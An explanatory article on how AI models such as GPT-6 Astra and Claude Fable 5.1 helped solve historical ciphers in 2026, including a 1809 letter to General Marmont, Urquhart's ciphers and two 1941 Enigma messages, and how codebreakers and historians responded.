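# How codebreakers and historians reacted when AI solved centuries-old ciphers in 2026

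## What are historical ciphers, and who tries to break them?

A historical cipher is a message encrypted in the past, by hand or with an early machine. Such messages survive in diplomatic and military letters, private correspondence, spies' reports and the papers of secret societies, but the key needed to read them is usually lost. Experts estimate that around 1% of the manuscripts in the world's archives and libraries are still wholly or partly in cipher, as Aliyeva reported in *AI developed in Sweden decodes historical ciphers* (2026).

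For decades, a small group of academics and hobbyists tried to break historical ciphers. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve many that the group had been unable to read, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The news agency AFP reported on 16 October that some codebreakers had "mixed feelings", in a story that The Straits Times ran as *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

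### How the ciphers work

Suppose a soldier wants to send a friend the message MEET AT NOON. This readable message is the plaintext. The two have agreed to replace every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so the soldier writes NFFU BU OPPO, which is the ciphertext. The rule they agreed on is the key, and the friend uses it to decipher the note, turning the ciphertext back into plaintext. Recovering the plaintext without the key is called codebreaking.

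The soldier's cipher is a simple substitution, in which each sign always stands for the same letter. The key can be any table that pairs the 26 letters with 26 signs, not just a shift, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ such tables. Simple substitution is still weak, because it preserves patterns in the language. The double E in MEET becomes a double F in NFFU, and the most common sign in a long English message probably stands for E.

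Homophonic substitution hides those habits by giving one letter several signs. If E can be 7, 31 or 58, the writer may spell MEET as 12 7 31 40 on one line and 12 58 7 40 on the next, and no single sign stands out. Many keys also had signs for whole words, so that 204 might mean "the king", and some had nulls, which are meaningless signs added to mislead. A key that combines letter signs with word signs is called a nomenclator. Most European ciphers from the 15th to the 18th century were of this mixed kind, according to Lasry's *Deciphering Historical Syllabic Ciphers*.

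Signs that stand for whole words are especially hard to decipher. A sign for a letter recurs often, and each appearance helps test a guess, but a sign for a person or a town may occur only once. Short messages are hard for the same reason.

### Two jobs, and usually two kinds of people

Before anyone can attack a cipher, someone has to transcribe it, turning the signs in a manuscript or photograph into text that a computer can handle. Marino Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues point out in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026) that when transcription and decipherment are separate stages, errors in the transcription carry through to the plaintext.

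Transcribing a cipher requires experience reading old handwriting. The transcriber must decide whether two slightly different hooks are two signs or one sign written carelessly, in an alphabet that the writer may have invented. Breaking the cipher requires statistics, programming, patience and a good knowledge of the language as people spelled it at the time. The News International, in *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), remarked that the two skills normally belong to different specialists.

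Each job also helps with the other. In October 2025 Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese codebreaker, matched the signs in a Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552 to the words of an existing decipherment. He wrote on his site Cryptiana (2025) that this was difficult partly because he could not read the decipherment's handwriting. Repeated signs in the ciphertext then showed him where he had misread it.

### Hobbyists and academics

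Tomokiyo is a good example of who does this work. He was on the team that deciphered more than fifty lost letters of Mary Stuart, Queen of Scots. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "history of cryptography"* describes the team as a computer scientist (George Lasry), a pianist (Norbert Biermann) and an astrophysicist. The press often makes the same mistake about Tomokiyo, who is a patent engineer and has never called himself an astrophysicist.

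Tomokiyo keeps a list on Cryptiana called "Unsolved Historical Ciphers", with transcriptions and appeals for help. In September 2025 he added a cipher from a letter that William Perwich, an English agent in Paris, had sent in 1670. It was a transposition cipher, which shuffles the letters of the plaintext without changing them. Tomokiyo tried various grids by hand and failed. Eight days after the cipher was posted, Biermann suggested that each line was one column of a grid with meaningless letters added at the end. The next day Lasry tested that idea with his own software and recovered most of the text, a complaint that the French king had grown cool towards his soldiers and was "wholly given up to his mistresses". While they were refining the solution, another codebreaker, Matthew Brown, sent in the same one independently.

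Professional historians use the list too. In October 2025, Angela Kreider, the editor of the Papers of James Madison, asked the community for help with a coded 1808 letter from the American minister in Paris.

Klaus Schmeh, an independent researcher in Germany, compiled a more popular catalogue, ScienceBlogs' *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages*. The Voynich manuscript, a book in an unknown script, is first. Lower entries include notes found on murder victims, a message carried by a wartime pigeon and two enciphered poems by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. Unsolved nomenclators share one entry, number 34, and Schmeh comments that a well-designed one can be impossible to break even today. He wrote the entries around 2017, and some have since been solved. Not every item hides a message. Schmeh calls the Beale cryptograms, which supposedly lead to buried treasure, a hoax.

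Frode Weierud's Crypto Cellar website covers Enigma, the cipher machine German forces used in the Second World War. Enigma changed its substitution with every letter typed, so its key is a set of machine settings rather than a table. Weierud and Geoff Sullivan broke their first German Army message in March 2003. According to CryptoCellar's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers*, their task was harder in one way than that of Britain's wartime codebreakers, who usually knew where a message had come from. Weierud and Sullivan also had to read the radio operators' handwriting, and sometimes introduced errors when they did. By 27 July 2026, *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (2026), a list kept by Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, had only 14 messages left from their 1941 collection. Most are short, and one has just 20 letters of ciphertext. CryptoCellar's *Codebreaker’s Honours Roll* names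 the first person to break a message. Others may try the same message until the keys appear, but a later break does not count as a first.

The academics meet at HistoCrypt, an annual conference on historical cryptology. The 2026 meeting, held in Amiens in June, drew 39 submissions, compared with an average of 24 in most earlier years. Eleven papers were about AI, and only a few were about unsolved ciphers. Academics and hobbyists are not sharply divided here, since Lasry and Schmeh sat on the programme committee as independent researchers alongside university staff.

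Many of the same people worked on DECRYPT, a project to read enciphered manuscripts automatically. Beáta Megyesi, a computational linguist, led it with 29.5 million Swedish kronor of public research money over seven years, according to Uppsala University's *The goal is to be able to automatically read enciphered, historical manuscripts* (2019). An eight-year successor, Descrypt, is under way at Stockholm. Michelle Waldispühl, a linguist who took part in DECRYPT, hoped for tools that anyone could use. An article from the University of Oslo suggested that in a few years a person might photograph a cipher with a phone and have the plaintext in seconds.

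### Six months for three pages

A hard cipher could take a lot of work to break, as a letter from the emperor Charles V shows. He wrote the three-page letter on 22 February 1547 to Jean de Saint-Mauris, his ambassador in France. Cécile Pierrot, a cryptographer at the Loria laboratory in Nancy, heard about it at a dinner in 2019 and found it in a local library two years later, as Bergey reported in *Emperor Charles V's secret code cracked after five centuries* (2022). Pierrot expected it to be easy to decipher.

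Pierrot began in December 2021 by giving every sign a name so that she could type the letter into a computer. *Deciphering Charles Quint*, by Pierrot, Desenclos and colleagues, counts 1,767 signs of about 125 kinds, but the counts are approximate because some signs look so alike. Trying every possible key would have taken longer than the age of the universe, according to Loria's press kit, *Près de cinq siècles de mystère enfin percés* (2022). Two colleagues joined her in February. They compared the letter with a French novel of 1532, in which E makes up 17.2% of the text. The most common sign in the letter made up only 8.3%, and it later turned out to mean N. They also looked for repeated runs of signs that might be words, and thought they had found *royaumes* (kingdoms) and *écuries* (stables), but this led nowhere.

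Camille Desenclos, a historian at the University of Picardy, directed the team to another archive, which held older dispatches to the same ambassador in Besançon, some with the plaintext written in the margin. With these the team rebuilt most of the key in a few days and saw why the counting had misled them. The cipher merged a consonant and the vowel after it into one sign, with a dot or dash to show which vowel it was. A sign with no mark meant the vowel was E, so a large share of the Es, the most common letter in French, were not written at all.

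One sign, shaped like a pin, still made no sense. It stood for someone, apparently a king, whose death worried Charles, but no king had died in early 1546, the date on the letter. Desenclos, a historian, realised that the writer had counted the year from Easter. By the modern calendar the letter belonged to 1547, and the dead king was Henry VIII of England. The work took about six months from the first transcription to the solution.

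Other ciphers took much less time to solve, even before any chatbot could do it, provided that an expert had the software and a decent transcription. In May 2022 Lasry sent Tomokiyo ten solutions at once, and Tomokiyo concluded on Cryptiana (2022) that Lasry's software could readily solve almost any cipher that worked mainly letter by letter, even one with many homophones. In April 2026 Tomokiyo asked for help with some unsolved ciphers from Charles V's correspondence, and Lasry replied immediately with solutions to two. Tomokiyo admitted on Cryptiana (2026) that he had already published one of them in 2023 and forgotten, and added that someone versed in Spanish should still go over the results.

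### AI tools before autumn 2026

Academic teams had been building AI for the rest of the job. They usually test it on the Borg cipher, a 17th-century manuscript of some 400 pages that uses 34 signs to conceal medical recipes, mostly in Latin. In June 2026 Megyesi's group at Stockholm University announced a tool that combines recognition of the signs with a model of the language. The tool had deciphered the Borg cipher in 28 minutes, where researchers had once needed weeks, though Aliyeva does not state how many of the pages that figure covers. The group chose this cipher to check the tool because its plaintext was already known, so the test produced no new text. Stockholm University's *The Borg Cipher* credits the original decipherment to an earlier project.

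Other software worked on the decipherment without reading the handwriting. *ALICE* (2025) describes a neural network for substitution ciphers that its developers tested on 256 letters of text from the same book. They enciphered the known Latin again with a random key and gave it to the network as a sequence of numbers.

General-purpose models seemed further behind. *Rashid* (2026), a March study of how language models pick up unfamiliar languages, included a test in which the model had to decipher simple substitution ciphers without knowing the key or the language. The model failed, and mistook Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. The study concluded that such models were "far from capable" of the task, but the solutions of autumn 2026 have made that conclusion out of date.

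A more encouraging result came from *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (HistoCrypt, 2026), in which Antal, Pavuk and Zajac asked how much of the job, from photograph to plaintext, ChatGPT could do. They used an online collection of 988 enciphered postcards, mainly from the early 20th century. These are far easier to break than a royal nomenclator because 836 of the 1,010 images with secret writing used substitution, mostly simple substitution. The researchers gave typical cards of increasing difficulty to two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2, then the company's flagship, worked in a mode that reasons step by step before answering, while GPT-4o was an older model without that ability.

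| Postcard | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for letters | Many misreadings; a few words of plaintext | Nearly correct transcription; plaintext with small mistakes |
| Pigpen, a cipher of angular signs taken from a grid | Wrong transcription, even with detailed instructions | Good transcription after corrections; correct plaintext once given the key |
| Mixed letters, digits and symbols | Failed to transcribe | Partial transcription; five words deciphered |
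| Text written in columns, some of them rotated | Read most columns but not the rotated ones | Almost perfect, once told about the rotation |
| Writing stretched until it is hard to read | Failed | Correct only after the researchers fed back an image it had made |

GPT-5.2 did better on every card, and on the easiest one it corrected some of its own misreadings while deciphering. It still needed a lot of help. When the researchers told it to find the Pigpen key by trying possibilities, it failed, but it found the right version on the web after a second request. It presented one partly wrong reading of the stretched text with great confidence. The first request for a Pigpen card took 15 to 25 minutes, later ones often took half an hour or more, and some attempts ran out of time before producing an answer.

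The published results cover one card of each type and two models from one company, and Antal and colleagues do not offer them as a statistical measure of what AI can do. They acknowledge that the images may have been in the models' training data, though in most cases the database held no solutions to copy. They write that the cards are mostly trivial for an expert with a pencil or the right program. They had in mind amateur codebreakers and postcard collectors with no training in cryptology, who could now try a cipher without having to find or build a separate tool for each step.

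## How was the letter to Napoleon's general read after 217 years?

The letter that made headlines in October 2026 was a much bigger task than the postcards. It contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, nobody had transcribed it, and the only available image was a poor scan. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at the US cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, had never broken a cipher before. He gave the scan to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and had a French text about six hours later.

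### The letter Napoleon asked for

In February 1809 Austria decided to go to war with France. Napoleon had deposed the Spanish royal family the year before and given their throne to his brother. The court in Vienna concluded that the Habsburgs, Austria's rulers, would be next unless they attacked while Napoleon's best troops were still in Spain. A whole French corps had surrendered there in July 1808, which encouraged those in Vienna who wanted war. The Austrian emperor's brother, Archduke Charles, had spent three years rebuilding the army. It now had 340,000 regular soldiers and, on paper, a militia of 240,000, as Church recounts in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (2026), the article in which he published his solution.

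General Auguste de Marmont, a friend of Napoleon, commanded about 13,000 men in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Austrian territory lay between him and every other French army. Some reports call him Marshal Marmont, but he became a marshal only in July 1809, after the battle of Wagram, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026).

On 16 March Napoleon wrote from Paris to his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy. He told Eugène to send Marmont a letter in cipher saying where all the French and allied armies stood, and to have "un officier intelligent" carry it. The phrase means a clever officer, but The News International reported it as an intelligence officer.

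The surviving letter is the one Eugène sent or, as Church allows, another written to the same order. It opens with a line of ordinary French telling Marmont that he must have received letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month. If the month was March, Eugène was writing after the 20th, so the letter cannot date from 16 March. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives that date, but it was the date of Napoleon's order. Church places the letter in the two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria in April.

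Twenty-four rows of two-digit numbers, stray letters and invented signs follow the first line. They turned out to be a military briefing, mostly a list of commanders with their positions and the size of their forces, including troops in Bavaria, Saxony, Poland and Italy. Eugène also reported Austrian forces at Laybach (now Ljubljana), Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg. He assured Marmont that the Russians, then France's allies, were marching against Austria, and that Austria "court à sa perte" (is heading for ruin).

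The letter tells Marmont how to behave once he is ordered to move, but does not itself give that order. He must not let himself be intimidated by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" (a few troops or a gathering of rabble). Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to reassure an isolated commander.

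Historians already knew much of this. Surviving correspondence between Napoleon and Eugène covers the same armies in the same order, with similar numbers, according to Linternaute. The deciphered letter adds some detail about the Austrian deployments, Marmont's position and the French plans. Eugène's remark there about rabble also suggests how Napoleon might have ended a sentence in his letter of 16 March that stops at "par une poignée de…" ("by a handful of…"). La Presse de Tunisie cautions that Eugène was paraphrasing, so his letter cannot prove which word Napoleon used.

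The letter had appeared in print with the year 1807, but Church corrected this to 1809 by comparing the deciphered text with Napoleon's correspondence.

### What Church did

Church got the idea in September 2026, when he saw a post by Carter Leffen, who was not a cryptographer either. The post was about a German Army Enigma message from 1941 that GPT-6 Astra had broken in about ten hours. According to the account Schneier quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), where the name is spelled Leffer, Leffen had only asked the model to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on the Crypto Cellar site.

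Through the post, Church found Tomokiyo's list of unsolved ciphers, which included an "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)". The entry quoted the line of ordinary French and described the type of cipher. According to Church, it also mentioned that Marmont's code in 1811 had only about 150 entries, which suggested that the 1807 code was small too.

The list did not include the ciphertext. Church needed a picture of the letter from a 1969 article about ciphers under Napoleon by a Lieutenant-Colonel Vilcoq. The article appeared in the *Revue historique des Armées*, a French army journal that the academic archive Persée later put online. The scan is 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, which leaves roughly 19 pixels for each sign.

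News reports describe the source of the same image differently. The News International wrote of a blurry reproduction from a 1969 army journal, while AFP, in the story carried by The Straits Times, wrote that the letter had lain ignored in an online academic archive. The image appeared first in the printed journal and then online on Persée. All the recent accounts go back to this reproduction, not to the original manuscript.

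Church gave Astra one prompt and one image, according to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*. Astra also used a partial table for the cipher, compiled by Daniel Tant, a historian of cryptology, and available on the website of ARCSI, a French association of cipher and information-security specialists. Church credits the table with 33 letter values. Linternaute reports that Astra found the table during its own research.

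Tant's values accounted for 435 of the 1,300 signs in the letter. Astra had to work out the other 865, and Church has published an outline of how it did so:

1. Astra cut the image into rows and gave a provisional name to every mark that looked different. This produced 175 names, some of them for the same sign written in slightly different ways.
2. It filled in the values from Tant's table, along with one word, *conséquent*, that the writer had left in ordinary letters.
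3. A program tried out letters for the remaining signs. It scored each attempt by comparing short runs of letters with those in French books by Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont himself.
4. Some signs kept spoiling otherwise good French, so Astra tested whether they stood for whole words. It found 29 that did, including the signs for *vous* and *général*.
5. Astra went back to the image to check each proposed value, and kept it only if it improved the French everywhere the sign occurred.

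Five signs remain uncertain because each occurs only once.

In the postcard experiments, GPT-5.2 had needed the researchers' help with most of the cards, but Church reports that Astra transcribed and deciphered the letter in a single piece of work. It could also return to the picture when a doubtful sign made no sense in French, so a transcription mistake did not have to carry through to the plaintext.

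Comparing the six hours spent on this letter with the roughly six months spent on Charles V's overstates how much faster the model was. The letters were of a similar size, but Pierrot's team had no part of the key for much of that time, while Astra had Tant's table to build on from an early stage. The two ciphers also worked differently.

The six hours also include only the model's running time. "I didn't believe it at first," Church told Live Science. He spent some evenings reviewing the result, then asked Tomokiyo to check it. He also reran the analysis without the historical texts connected with Napoleon and Marmont, to make sure the model had not composed a plausible letter from them. Tomokiyo has since marked the letter as solved on his list.

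Church published the solution on 18 September, about a week after seeing Leffen's post. He included a script that regenerates the plaintext, so others could repeat the last step. The solution drew wider attention after he wrote about the letter on X on 30 September. La Presse de Tunisie covered the story the next day, and reports in several other languages followed within a week.

Church told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. His part was to choose the problem, give the model the image and check its output.

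### What "unsolved for 217 years" means

Many reports emphasized the letter's age. Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026), for example, described a cipher that "had gone unsolved for more than two centuries". Nobody had published a solution in that time, but there is little sign that generations of experts had tried and failed, as the wording may suggest.

The 217 years are the age of the letter. Marmont presumably had the key, so he could have read the letter in 1809 if it reached him. Later codebreakers had no published copy to work on until Vilcoq's article appeared 160 years later. Outsiders then had 57 years in which to try, and for some of that time the picture of the letter was available only in printed copies of a specialist journal.

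Church describes only one earlier attempt, made by Daniel Bourdeau in 2026. Bourdeau had fully or partly read more than thirty ciphers from lists like Tomokiyo's in a few weeks, apparently also with AI. He looked at the Marmont letter but did not solve it. The reason appears in notes that Church quotes, which seem to be Bourdeau's. Their writer could not find the ciphertext and wrote, "There is nothing to work on." The attempt ended before any codebreaking began, so it is not evidence of how hard the cipher was.

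Tant's table is better evidence that someone had made progress. ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont* has signs for most letters of the alphabet, followed by a list of common words with no signs beside them. The page gives no source for the values. Tant may have worked them out from a letter or copied them from an incomplete key.

News reports differ on whether anyone had used the table on this letter before Astra did. 凤凰网 reported that researchers had already identified 33 of the signs but could get no further because the full codebook was lost. The News International reported that nobody had connected the table with the letter. The second account is easier to believe because the two documents were labelled differently. Tomokiyo's list had the letter under Marmont and 1807, whereas ARCSI has the table under Grammont and 1809, so a person searching for one could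 easily have missed the other. Even someone who had both could have filled in only a third of the signs, and none of those that stand for words.

The News International was more careful, writing that the letter had gone "without a full reading". That phrase allows for Tant's work and does not imply a long history of failure.

Church wrote on X that the cipher itself was not difficult, and that cryptographers could easily have broken it if they had put in the time and energy. In his view, the hard part was the combination of transcribing and cataloguing the signs, breaking the cipher and translating the result. AFP reported that the task could have taken weeks without digital tools.

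Nobody has tested that estimate, and codebreakers already had digital tools. The Marmont letter mostly uses the letter-by-letter type of cipher that Lasry's software could already solve in 2022, although its 29 word signs would have made it harder. With a good transcription, an expert might have needed much less than weeks. But someone would first have had to find the picture on Persée and sort 1,300 tiny, blurred signs by hand.

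Few people had much reason to try to decipher the letter. Historians "have more important problems to solve", Church told AFP, so ciphers like this one often go unattended. The letter had also been wrongly dated to 1807, and anyone who believed that date had no reason to compare it with Napoleon's order of March 1809, which sets out much of what the letter contains.

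## Which other old ciphers did AI solve in 2026?

Five people used general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to read six old ciphers, completely or almost completely, between 31 August and 20 September 2026. The ciphers were the Marmont letter, two number puzzles by a 17th-century writer, a German radio message from 1918 and two Enigma messages from 1941.

By 16 October the new models had produced dozens of new solutions, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times. Tomokiyo told AFP that since mid-September people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list. He wrote on his website that 2026 would be remembered as a "turning point".

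The table lists the six documented cases. The third column gives the first year outsiders could have worked on each cipher, which is often much later than the year it was written.

| Cipher | Length | Public since | Solution | Model and user | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urquhart's two lines, 1653 | 64 numbers | 1653 | 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1, Geby Jaff | 44 minutes |
| Urquhart's longer poem, 1652 | 285 numbers | 1652 | 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1, Geby Jaff | Not given |
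| Enigma message MVUEH, 1941 | 82 letters | 2005 | 15 September | GPT-6 Astra, Carter Leffen | Two days |
| German radio message, 1918 | 170 letters | 2017 or earlier | 17 September | GPT-6 Astra, "prinz" | Not given |
| Letter to Marmont, 1809 | About 1,300 signs | 1969 | 18 September | GPT-6 Astra, Carter Church | Six hours |
| Enigma message FMNGI, 1941 | 63 letters | 2005 | 20 September | Claude Opus 5, Jack Willis | Not given |

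### Urquhart's prayers for the king

Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, spent months trying to get a model to solve an important cipher. None produced a solution that held up until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, as Jaff (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*.

Jaff let the model choose a cipher, but told it to avoid any that had already been solved or could support many plausible answers. It was also to avoid the hardest ciphers, such as the fourth part of Kryptos, an enciphered sculpture at the CIA's headquarters, which thousands of people had already worked on. To encourage the model, Jaff told it to read about the mathematical problems Fable had solved and said a cipher should be easy in comparison.

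The model looked at several ciphers, dropped those on which it was making no progress and settled on the Cyphral Distich, a pair of lines of 32 numbers each that Sir Thomas Urquhart printed at the end of his book *Logopandecteision* in 1653. The model solved it in 44 minutes without further help from Jaff. That time may not include choosing the cipher, since the post also describes the task more loosely as done within a day.

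The journal *Notes and Queries* presented the Distich as an open problem in 1899, and Schmeh put it on his list of the top 50. According to Jaff, people had tried to solve it as a substitution cipher, but the numbers refer to words in Urquhart's own book. The lines come straight after 32 numbered paragraphs, and Urquhart emphasizes the number 32 in the text, but earlier codebreakers apparently missed the connection.

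The plaintext is a rhyming prayer that begins "O God uphold King Charls the Second" and asks God to make him supreme ruler of the land. England was a republic in 1653 and Charles was in exile, so Urquhart, a committed royalist, had good reason to hide it.

Jaff found the answer "quite embarrassing for humans in hindsight" and did not think the model's codebreaking was extraordinary. Jaff thought the model's strength was identifying this puzzle as unusually easy.

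Fable then applied the same idea to a longer cipher in *The Jewel*, which Urquhart had published a year earlier. The result was an eight-line prayer for Charles to reign over the English, Scots and Irish in place of "this usurp'd authoritie", followed by "Amen, so be it". Nine letters in the fifth line make no sense. The model's report suggested Urquhart had made a mistake or the printer had got some numbers wrong. Fable had worked from an online transcription of the book, and readers of Schneier on Security (2026) were soon asking libraries about the surviving copies.

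### The Enigma message that Astra chose

Two weeks later GPT-6 Astra broke the Enigma message that gave Church the idea for his own attempt. The model had picked it from the unbroken messages on Weierud's site. On 15 September Carter Leffen, the developer who had set the model to work, sent Weierud the result to check. In *The MVUEH Break* (2026), Weierud confirmed that the key and plaintext were correct.

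Schneier quoted the spelling Leffer from Weierud's article, but Weierud wrote Leffen when he commented under Schneier's post on 22 September. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026), a French news report, also uses Leffen, as did Church, so that spelling is probably right. Carter Leffen and Carter Church are different people.

MVUEH is the five-letter group that identifies the message. A German radio station sent the message to the quartermaster of the SS division Totenkopf on 10 July 1941, less than three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The sender, probably named Waschbusch, was in a place called Rosenow. He asked which route to take and requested an immediate reply by radio.

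Tyson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* that the message went online in 2005. Weierud writes that every attempt to solve it since then had failed. Codebreakers had 21 years to work on it and, unlike with the Marmont letter, they had really tried.

Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages*, a page about messages the team failed to break in 2003 and 2004, attributes some failures to message length and others to awkward plaintext or the machine's plug connections. The transcription of one message, MVUEH, also contained several errors, and an Enigma wheel that rarely moves had turned partway through the message. The sender had also used a key quite different from the one for the rest of that day's messages.

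A clue came from another message, SIPVX, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. The same station received it on the same day and logged it immediately after MVUEH. Its key was also unusual but did not work on MVUEH. Astra quickly suspected that the two messages might have similar contents. It used the repeated place name as a crib (a phrase the codebreaker guesses is in the plaintext) and wrote its own software to test the guess.

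The two plaintexts are almost identical. MVUEH is twelve letters shorter, partly because SIPVX repeats the signature and partly because whoever enciphered MVUEH left the *i* out of *Bitte* (please).

A recent archive find may have helped as well. Leffen's page, *MVUEH* (2026), explains that the message survives in two copies, one made when it was sent and one when it was received. The copies disagree in places, and a single wrong letter can make a correct key look wrong. The number on the outgoing copy belongs to a series that Weierud added to his site after finding new collections in the German federal archives in July 2026, so earlier codebreakers probably had only the faulty received copy.

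Weierud writes that Astra broke the message "entirely on its own" and that Leffen only pointed it to the site. Leffen's page uses "we" throughout, even for the choice of message, and does not separate his part from the model's. The page also notes that this was not the original breaking of Enigma, which Polish mathematicians first broke in 1932.

Reports also differ on how long the work took. Leffen's page describes a two-day investigation on 14 and 15 September, and Weierud also gives two days. Life.ru's *ИИ за 10 часов взломал немецкий шифр «Энигмы»* (2026) reported ten hours, the figure Church had seen. Both figures could be right if the model ran for ten hours and the two days included checking the sources. The dates mean that Church published his solution at most three or four days after Leffen's post, rather than about a week.

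Weierud thought a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months. He had spent several weeks himself on archive files that appear in Astra's logs, but he could not tell where the model had found the references.

### A message from the Black Sea

On 17 September a blogger writing as prinz published another Astra solution, this time from number 46 on Schmeh's list, a group of German radio messages from the First World War. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes just one message, though some headlines could give the impression that the model solved the whole group. Codebreakers, including Lasry, had already read hundreds of others, and more than a dozen remained unread.

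The Germans had introduced the cipher, called ADFGVX, in 1918. Its ciphertext contains only those six letters, which are easy to tell apart in Morse code. The cipher combines substitution with transposition, so the signs for a single letter end up in different parts of the message. Georges Painvin, a French codebreaker, broke the system by hand that year and reportedly worked on it until he became ill, as Williams (2026) recounts in *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally*.

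A German station sent this message on 27 November 1918, sixteen days after the armistice on the western front. It reported that an English cruiser had arrived at Sevastopol, in Crimea, and that an allied squadron would follow on the 26th. The cruiser's arrival date is partly garbled and ends in a 4. Astra looked up the log of HMS Canterbury, which had reached Sevastopol on 24 November, two days before an allied squadron.

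The key was a German word already in print in a history of military ciphers by J. Rives Childs. The Germans were supposed to have started using it on 9 December, nearly two weeks after they sent this message. Astra suggested that earlier codebreakers had overlooked it for that reason. Nobody knows why the sender used it early.

The blogger does not say how long the model took or what instructions it received, and says only that the message was unsolved "to my knowledge". Williams was also cautious, reporting that Astra had "apparently" cracked it. He was more impressed by Painvin's work without a computer.

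### A second Enigma message within a week

Leffen's success encouraged Jack Willis to try the Crypto Cellar messages. On 20 September, five days after Leffen sent in his solution, Willis broke one with Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. He told Weierud the next day, and Weierud gave the details in his comment on Schneier's blog on 22 September. The message, FMNGI, dates from 31 July 1941 and is 63 letters long, even shorter than MVUEH.

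Begeek describes Willis as a cryptanalyst and reports that he guided the model much more than Leffen had. Their crib was the signature of Hartjenstein, an officer whose name ends many messages in the collection. Neither Weierud's comment nor Begeek's report gives the rest of the plaintext. FMNGI is therefore the least fully described of the six solutions, and also the clearest case of an experienced codebreaker using a model as a tool.

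The Czech journalist Kurfürst (2026), in *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války*, writes that the failed attempts on both Enigma messages go back to 2005. After the two breaks, Weierud told the press that seven unbroken messages were left, plus one whose plaintext was known but whose key was not. In July, his site had listed 14 unbroken messages from its 1941 collection. The two solutions don't explain the whole difference, so either people broke others in between or the two figures count different sets of messages.

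### Why so many fell at once

The total number of solutions is less certain than these cases. AFP did not report how many ciphers were on Tomokiyo's list, so his "most" does not give a total, but Daniel Bourdeau's thirty or more full and partial solutions suggest that "dozens" is realistic.

People were already solving ciphers on Tomokiyo's list before the new models appeared. One was in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark. The enciphered paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis, but in February 2026 Sergey Ryabov found a letter Danzay wrote four years later, with the plaintext in the margin, and used it to reconstruct the key, according to Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026).

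Lasry had already produced a sudden batch of solutions with his own software. But he is a specialist, whereas Church and Leffen were newcomers using products that anyone could buy.

Better models are part of the explanation. Jaff had tried other models for months without success, which suggests that Fable 5.1 could do something they could not. Jaff was not sure, and thought other leading models might also have solved the Distich because the clue was so simple. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) compared the result with AI's successes in mathematics and wrote that AI is good at work involving "lots of searching and testing".

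Jaff also argued that many of these puzzles had gone unsolved for lack of human attention. Someone had to care enough to spend hours or days on obscure reading and on ideas that might lead nowhere. A model could try one cipher after another and abandon those that looked hopeless. The hobbyists' online lists made this easier, and Jaff and Leffen did not have to pick a cipher.

In most of the six cases, useful information was already available. Tant had published part of the key to the Marmont letter, and Childs had printed the keyword for the 1918 message. Shovkoplyas had broken a near-copy of MVUEH, and Urquhart's own books held the key to both of his ciphers. Tomokiyo expects some of the ciphers left on his list to stay unsolved for years because AI has less material of this kind to work with.

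News of each success also brought in more people. Leffen's post led Church to Tomokiyo's list and Willis to the Enigma messages within a week.

These successes do not show how often models fail. Fable gave up on other ciphers before it reached Urquhart's, and Jaff does not say how many. People who fail to solve a cipher with a model also have little reason to write about the attempt.

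## What did codebreakers and historians welcome?

Carter Church and Geby Jaff, who had both solved ciphers with an AI model, were pleased that AI could work through documents nobody else had found time for. Frode Weierud and the security technologist Bruce Schneier admired how GPT-6 Astra broke an Enigma message. Historians were more interested in what AI could do for their archives, and several whom journalists quoted were talking about projects that involve no codebreaking.

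### Documents nobody had time for

"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told AFP in a story carried by The Straits Times. Older codebreaking methods work, but they take so much time and labour that historians leave many ciphers alone. Attempting one with an AI model takes much less of both.

Jaff drew a similar lesson from Urquhart's ciphers. Claude Fable 5.1 "just kept looking until it found it", and Jaff thought the same persistence might help with forgotten conjectures and archival puzzles. Jaff argued that such problems had until then lacked human attention.

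An earlier case, which involved no chatbot, supports both of them. On 4 August 2025 Ruth Selman of the UK National Archives published William Perwich's 1670 letter from Paris as a challenge to readers. By late September codebreakers had sent her two solutions, as Selman recounts in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*. The letter had apparently gone unread because nobody had brought it to codebreakers' attention.

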